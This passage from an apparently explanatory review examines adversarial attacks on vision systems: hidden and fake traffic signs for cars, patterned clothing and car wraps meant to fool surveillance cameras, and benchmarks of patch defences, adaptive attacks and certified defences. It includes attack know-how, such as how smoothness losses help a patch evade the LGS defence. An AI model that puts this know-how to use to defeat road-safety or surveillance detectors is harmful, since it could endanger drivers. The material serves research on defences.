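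Three runs, or three wearers in a clothing trial, are too few to establish a success rate of 100% or 0%. A pattern that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The team also did not test a sign with an unoptimised sticker, so the two successes may be partly due to the stickers covering part of the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test. This method assumes that all of a brand's models use similar systems.

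#### Signs that the car remembers

To test how long the cars kept a sign in memory, the researchers parked in front of one, showed it for one or three seconds and removed it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there. Trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. A false sign has the opposite advantage. If *f<sub>j</sub>* is the attack's success rate in the *j*-th interval long enough for the car to memorise a sign, then

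$$P_{hide} = \prod_j f_j, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - f_j)$$

Over five intervals, an attack that has an 80% chance of hiding a sign in each interval hides it in all five only 33% of the time. A false sign that has just a 20% chance of being accepted by the detector in each interval is accepted at least once 67% of the time.

The researchers applied this calculation to printed stop signs filmed at up to 30 metres. On detectors that the attacker had not used, the average success rate of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For false signs made with the method from *Seeing isn't Believing*, the calculated transfer rate was 64.2%. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, although memory should help this attack most.

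The cars' memory of signs may explain why some attacks failed on the road, and Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. But C1 resisted all six patterns without showing any such memory, and C2, the only car that an attack fooled, did remember signs. An ordinary failure of the patterns to transfer could explain C1's results.

The low test speed probably also made it harder to hide a sign. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 13 chances to do so over 30 metres at 5 mph, but fewer than three at 25 mph. By the researchers' formula, a pattern that has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for the whole distance 5% of the time at 5 mph and 55% of the time at 25 mph. The test may therefore underestimate the danger on an ordinary street. However, some cars may also get sign locations from a map, which could protect them on a street but not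 in the test, because no map would have included signs put up on a car park roof. The researchers informed all the manufacturers of their results but do not report any fixes.

### Two demonstrations in August 2026

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in computer-generated patterns at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. He had worked with the car channel Donut Media to wrap the car and drive it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

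That claim rests on his word. TechSpot doesn't give the number of passes or a result for an unwrapped car, and it reports no independent test or reply from Flock. Donut Media planned to release a video, but the video would not be an independent check because Donut Media helped make the wrap.

Swearingen also said that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source algorithms he tested, though not necessarily with a single pattern. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he says he is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". The same article describes his 31.7 million tests as digital.

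hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project, lists the 11 as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. If that is correct, none of them is a licence-plate reader, and the results say little about the car. The post also reports that in simulation, a person detector taken from commercial cameras missed people in patterned clothes in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The project reportedly compares its patterns with plain black clothes, which is a sensible control, but the post gives no miss rate for black clothes in that test.

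Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes from the 11 algorithms that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. That doesn't follow, because a product built on an open-source network may use different weights and thresholds. Swearingen had also so far raised more than $40,000 by selling patterned clothes. Each garment was to have its own pattern, so a test of one would not show whether another worked.

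The artist Simon Weckert makes narrower claims for a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) writes that he computed the pattern with the released code for AdvTexture, the repeating texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues, and tested it on YOLO detectors. He warns that the results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and makes no claim about any government system.

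404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes a "PERSON" box that disappeared whenever the reporter held up the shirt in front of them and returned when they took it away. A Gizmodo writer apparently replicated the YOLO result as well, in *Trend Alert Is Anti-AI Fashion This Season's Hottest New Look*. But a shirt held in front of the body also hides much of it, so the same test with an ordinary shirt would be needed to show what the pattern contributes.

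Weckert photographed and filmed his shirt at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, where police had recently installed cameras that analyse behaviour. He says that outsiders cannot test that system and that its manufacturer's name is secret. The YOLO demonstrations do not show how the police system would respond to the shirt.

### Privacy and security

Swearingen wants people to be able to opt out of automated tracking, and calls privacy "a fundamental right". He says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. Weckert objects that software that detects punches also has to classify dancing and hugging, so it analyses everyone without specific cause for suspicion. He presents the shirt as a visible sign that not everyone consents to this, rather than as a way to evade the police, so it can serve its purpose even if it fools no camera.

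Others worry that the patterns could be misused. Thys and colleagues warned in 2019 that someone might use a patch to get past a security camera. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in the US says malicious patterns placed near roads could create chaos for vehicles with object detectors.

Intruders and protesters need different levels of reliability from an adversarial pattern. An intruder may be able to study one camera and choose when to approach it, while a protester may pass dozens of unknown cameras, any one of which could identify them. A pattern that works only occasionally could therefore worry a building's owner and still be unsafe for a protester to rely on.

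In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier fears that such clothing is "mostly security theater" and does not want people to rely on it by mistake. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a critique of physical tests, also warns that people who use poorly tested methods to evade detection may face great danger. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the critique found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight, and it recommended that researchers also consider body shape and mobility aids.

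Schneier points out that even a well-tested garment could stop working after a software update. Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot quickly develop defences against them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking them.

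## Tests of defences

A defender could remove patches from the image before detection or train the detector to cope with them. Either defence may stop existing patches but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a new patch to get past it.

### Four kinds of defence

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), published in 2019, finds the regions of an image where neighbouring pixels differ most and smooths them, on the assumption that an adversarial patch has sharper colour changes than the rest of the scene.

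Other defences find the patch and cover it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested eight of these, which look for different signs of a patch:

- SAC uses a segmentation network trained to outline patches.
- Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the detector's list of classes, and NAPGuard uses a separate detector trained to find patches, including naturalistic ones.
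- PAD uses Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to find areas that don't fit their surroundings.
- NutNet tries to rebuild each part of the image with a network that has learned only from ordinary pictures, and masks the parts that look wrong. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and repaint the area.
- Jedi looks for high entropy, meaning pixel values that are unusually hard to predict. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity in a network's internal layers.

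Most of these defences paint the suspicious area black or grey. Filling it with a plausible background instead made little difference overall.

Adversarial training trains the detector on images that contain attacks, without altering the pictures it is later given. Certified defences run the detector on many copies of the picture, each with a different part masked. They combine the results in a way that lets researchers prove that no patch up to a given size can change the outcome, even if the attacker knows the defence.

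### Nine defences against 94 patches

Zheng's group used 13 attacks, including the 2019 patch, T-SEA, AdvTexture and naturalistic patches. The eleven detectors ranged from YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN to the transformer-based Deformable DETR. The group ran eight of the attacks against all eleven detectors and the other five against one or two, which gave 94 patches, and pasted each patch into 1,000 images. The attacker had each detector's weights but, in the main test, did not adapt the patches to the defence.

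The table gives average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the detectors. The third column gives the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | Mean AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | Mean AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | | 92.70% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
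| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

The three best defences performed almost equally well on average, each restoring about three quarters of the AP that the patches had removed. Even a perfect mask might not restore all of it, because the black square still covers part of the person. The table has no result for a plain square, which would test this.

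NutNet's worst result was better than the worst result of any other defence, and it was among the fastest. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 15 minutes. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard barely changed AP on clean images, but LGS lowered it by 6 points and NutNet by 3. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes these drops partly to the fact that LGS and NutNet tend to mistake the background for a patch.

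#### Finding the patch and saving the detection

Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. Zheng and colleagues reject this measure because it ranks the defences wrongly. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

Their figures for the 2019 patch show that IoU, the overlap between mask and patch, can be misleading. IoU was almost the same for NutNet (20.8%) and SAC (20.9%), but AP was 72.3% with NutNet and 52.4% with SAC. One possible reason is that very different errors can produce the same IoU. For a 100-pixel patch, a mask that covers the whole patch and 400 pixels of background has an IoU of 0.2. A mask that covers 20 pixels of the patch and no background has the same IoU, but it leaves most of the pattern visible.

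#### Naturalistic and printed patches

NAPGuard raised AP by 42.6 points against T-SEA, but by only 7.8 against the 2021 naturalistic patch and 2.8 against a naturalistic patch made with a diffusion model. The naturalistic patches had done less damage, so there was less to recover, but NAPGuard also recovered a smaller share of the loss. Measured against the clean average of 92.7%, it recovered 76% of the loss from T-SEA, 40% from the 2021 patch and 13% from the diffusion patch.

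Zheng and colleagues think the defences miss these patches because they were trained on different ones. When they retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own, more varied collection, AP rose by an average of 15.09 points across 21 comparisons. SAC's AP against the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak* rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, although the new training images didn't include that pattern. Without that result, the average gain was 12.5 points.

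They also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres, under five light levels and from various angles. Defences that had worked on pasted patches generally worked on the printed ones too, but PAD did worse than many of the others because it wrongly flagged people as patches. The test has 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, so it is better suited to comparing defences than to judging how well they handle any one print.

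### When the attacker knows the defence

If a defence is differentiable, an attacker can add its output to the loss and optimise a patch that both fools the detector and evades the defence. Zheng's group reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five of the defences and designed new ones for the rest. These attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD remained fairly robust.

PAD may have held up mainly because the attack on it was weak. The researchers could not compute gradients through Segment Anything, so they only made the patch resemble its surroundings. An attack that used PAD's outputs to search for a patch might have done better. The same doubt applies to DIFFender, which they say is robust because its randomness makes its gradients hard to use. Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing. These defences look for properties that help a patch work, so a patch that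 suppresses its entropy or the activity it causes also becomes a weaker attack.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same defences against adaptive versions of the 2019 attack. The table compares these results with the non-adaptive ones, all for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | AP, patches made without the defence in mind (Zheng and colleagues) | AP, adaptive 2019 attack (Li and colleagues) |
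|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.81% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.55% | 24.1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.77% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.08% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.78% | 57.1% |

The two columns come from different photographs and attacks, so the size of each drop is only approximate, but the ranking of the defences nearly reverses under adaptive attacks. LGS, second best against ordinary patches, did worse than no defence against adaptive ones. SAC still helped noticeably in Li's test, but Zheng's group found it easy to bypass, so the result also depends on who designs the adaptive attack.

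Patterned clothes were much harder to defend against. In rendered scenes, Li and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training. None raised average precision (AP) above 6% against adaptive versions of the clothing patterns AdvTexture and AdvCaT.

### Smooth patches and gradient-based defences

LGS locates patches by their steep colour changes, which total variation (TV), the smoothness loss, tends to remove. Shrestha and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a patch optimised to still work when photographed might also be harder for LGS to locate.

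Zheng's adaptive attack on LGS adds the patch's smoothness to the loss, which makes it close to a direct test of the hypothesis. The team reports that LGS is easier to bypass this way than defences that look for more universal properties. This result supports the hypothesis for patches that an attacker smooths to escape LGS.

Ordinary TV seems to offer much less protection. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* notes that attackers optimise most current patches with TV, and that smoothing these patches further doesn't remove them effectively. The team therefore painted over the regions LGS found instead of smoothing them. This raised mean AP with LGS from 31% to 72%, so LGS must have found a large part of many smooth patches.

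One likely reason is that TV penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual change of the same size, so a patch made of flat areas with hard borders can have a low TV and still be detected by LGS. An attacker trying to avoid LGS would do better with the squared version of the loss.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and ordinary patches, so smoothness doesn't appear to explain why naturalistic patches evade defences.

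A cleaner test would vary only the TV weight used to compute the patches, then measure how often LGS finds each patch and how well each one works without a defence. Both measurements are necessary because a very smooth patch might escape LGS but still fail to hide anyone.

### Training on patches and faint noise

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

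Here *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct boxes, δ the attacker's change and θ the detector's weights. The inner step adjusts δ to raise the detector's loss, and the outer step adjusts θ to lower it.

Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, combines two kinds of change to an image. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random place near its centre. PBCAT divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes should affect the detector most. For a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the selected parts cover about 10% of the bounding box. Colour values inside the patch can change by up to 64 steps out of 255. PBCAT also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps.

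The training images contain no clothing textures, so AdvTexture and AdvCaT are unseen attacks. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN under white-box attacks computed against each version of the detector.

| Training | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

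The clean figures are for the INRIA photographs. PBCAT outperformed training with noise alone by 21.5 points against the patch, and by 29.7 and 16.8 points against the two textures. Because the attacker had full access to the defended detector, these results are much stronger evidence than a test with old patches.

AdvCaT almost never worked in *AdvReal*'s rendered clothing tests, but here it nearly eliminated correct detections by the ordinary Faster R-CNN. A camouflage pattern can evidently work when the attacker computes it against the detector being tested.

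PBCAT also did well against two unseen patch attacks, with an AP of 90.9% for T-SEA and 86.3% for the 2021 naturalistic patch. But Li's group computed those patches against the ordinary detector, so part of the improvement may come from the patches transferring poorly to the PBCAT-trained one. Adaptive patches, computed against the PBCAT-trained detector, would be a harder test.

The ablation suggests that the combination of techniques matters. Training with square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against the 2019 patch, slightly worse than ordinary training, and less than 2% against either texture. Adding noise raised the three results to 72.8%, 24.9% and 19.5%, and selecting parts by gradient raised them to 77.6%, 63.3% and 56.4%. The AdvTexture figure should match the 60.2% in the main table but doesn't, so a difference of a few points probably means little. Results also varied a lot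 with the settings, and keeping 70% of the parts instead of 50% lowered AP against AdvTexture to 19.0%. If the researchers chose the best settings using the same attacks, their final figures are somewhat too high.

The gains were less consistent on other detectors. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT reached 58.0% AP against the 2019 patch, about 28 points above training with noise (29.9%) but only about 4 above ordinary training (53.9%). On the transformer-based DN-DETR, PBCAT raised AP from 2.4% to 56.3% against the patch but reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

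Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with noise. Once trained, the detector needs no extra processing step. Li and colleagues didn't test YOLO detectors, because the method needs an adversarially pre-trained feature extractor and none was available for YOLO.

The PBCAT paper also tested its detector on four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, supplied by the researchers who designed those attacks. The detector found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no counts. The prints weren't made to defeat PBCAT, so the videos don't show how it would perform against a printed adaptive pattern.

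### A certificate for detectors

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across a picture. For each line, it masks everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this with the other side masked, making 120 masked pictures in total. Unless the patch crosses every line, at least one of the masks covers it completely.

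Suppose a patch covers someone's chest. If a defence masks everything above the waist, the detector may still recognise a person from the legs. The attacker can't change that result, because the masked picture is the same whatever the patch looks like.

The program also runs the detector on the full picture, where the patch can have any effect. Many of the boxes will be duplicates, so the program drops a box found in a masked picture if a box with the same label from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining boxes and replaces each group with the union of its boxes, which can't reduce how much of an object is covered.

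An attacker might try to use this pruning step to delete the box around the legs. Let *b<sub>m</sub>* be that box, *b<sub>gt</sub>* the person's true box and τ the 60% threshold. Any box that displaces *b<sub>m</sub>* must cover more than τ|*b<sub>m</sub>*| of its pixels. The only ones that can miss the person are those in the part of *b<sub>m</sub>* outside the true box. The displacing box must therefore cover more than this share of the person:

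$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

If the true box has 20,000 pixels and the box around the legs has 9,000, of which 1,000 lie outside the true box, the displacing box covers more than 5,400 pixels of the legs box. At least 4,400 of those pixels are inside the true box, or 22% of it. If nothing displaces the legs box, it covers 40% of the true box. Either way, the output contains a "person" box on the person. To certify the detection, Xiang and colleagues check that, for every possible position of the patch, some masked picture provides such a box.

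The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- There is only one patch. Two people who each wear one fall outside the main certificate.
- The attacker wants to hide an object. The proof doesn't prevent false detections.
- In the main results, any overlap with the object counts. One "person" box around the whole picture would therefore count as detecting everyone in it.
- Each certificate applies to a stated patch size and shape, and to a photograph with known true boxes.

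Only the defence's certificate requires a known patch size, although Zheng and colleagues describe the defence as requiring one. The program runs the same way for any patch.

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image on Pascal VOC photographs, with the YOLOR detector set to find 80% of the objects in clean images. They certified 58.9% of all objects when the patch had to be far from the object, 46.7% when it could be close, and 18.0% when it could cover part of the object. Most patches meant to hide people cover part of the person, as in the last case. A patterned outfit is even harder to defend against, because any mask that covers the whole outfit also covers most of the person.

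Masking lowered clean AP only from 94.3% to 92.9%, but the detector has to process 121 images instead of one. The researchers estimate that it could run at 25 frames per second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

When Zheng's group pasted a single T-SEA patch into images, YOLOv3's AP was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. NutNet did better against that patch, but the result doesn't guarantee how well it would do against a future one. ObjectSeeker's 18.0% is a guaranteed minimum for every patch that meets the assumptions.

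### Certificates for segmentation

A segmentation network has to label the pixels under a mask too. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues therefore fill each masked area with a computed reconstruction before running an ordinary network. They certify individual pixels.

Certified detection lets a patch change a label but ensures that doing so raises an alert. The program compares the network's labels for the full picture with its labels for copies that are each masked by a vertical strip. The strips are arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. Suppose the network labels a pixel "road" in the clean picture and in every masked copy. With a patch in the scene, the network still labels the pixel "road" in the copy that hides the patch. If the patch changes the label in the full picture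 to "pavement", the two labels disagree and the program raises an alert for that pixel.

Certified recovery keeps the original label by majority vote. The program divides the picture into columns as wide as the largest expected patch and makes five copies, with each column visible in only one of them. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies of the clean picture receive the same label, at least three still receive it under attack, which is enough for a majority.

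Both guarantees assume a single patch no larger than a size chosen in advance, because that size determines the masks. They also preserve the label from the clean picture even if that label is wrong, so the table counts only certified pixels whose labels are correct. The results are for BEiT-B, a transformer-based model, on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes.

| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
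|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| The same, averaged over classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| mIoU on clean pictures | 53.1% | 24.9% |

The averages over classes are much lower because large areas such as sky and road are easier to certify than small objects. Recovery also more than halves the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, since each copy hides most of the scene. Detection leaves the labels unchanged but raises many false alerts. Yatsura and colleagues define the 20% false alert rate as a share of correctly labelled pixels, but their figures are consistent only if it is a share of all pixels. In that case, about 24% of correctly labelled pixels raise an alert when there is no patch.

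Shekhar's and Nesti's groups attacked segmentation with larger patches than those in this table, covering 1.9% to 8.6% of the image. In a smaller test on 200 images, certified detection performed well with patches of up to 5%, while recovery gradually declined as the size rose to 2%. Speed is another obstacle to using these defences in a moving car, since certifying 2,000 images on five graphics cards took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or roughly 2 and 4 seconds per image.
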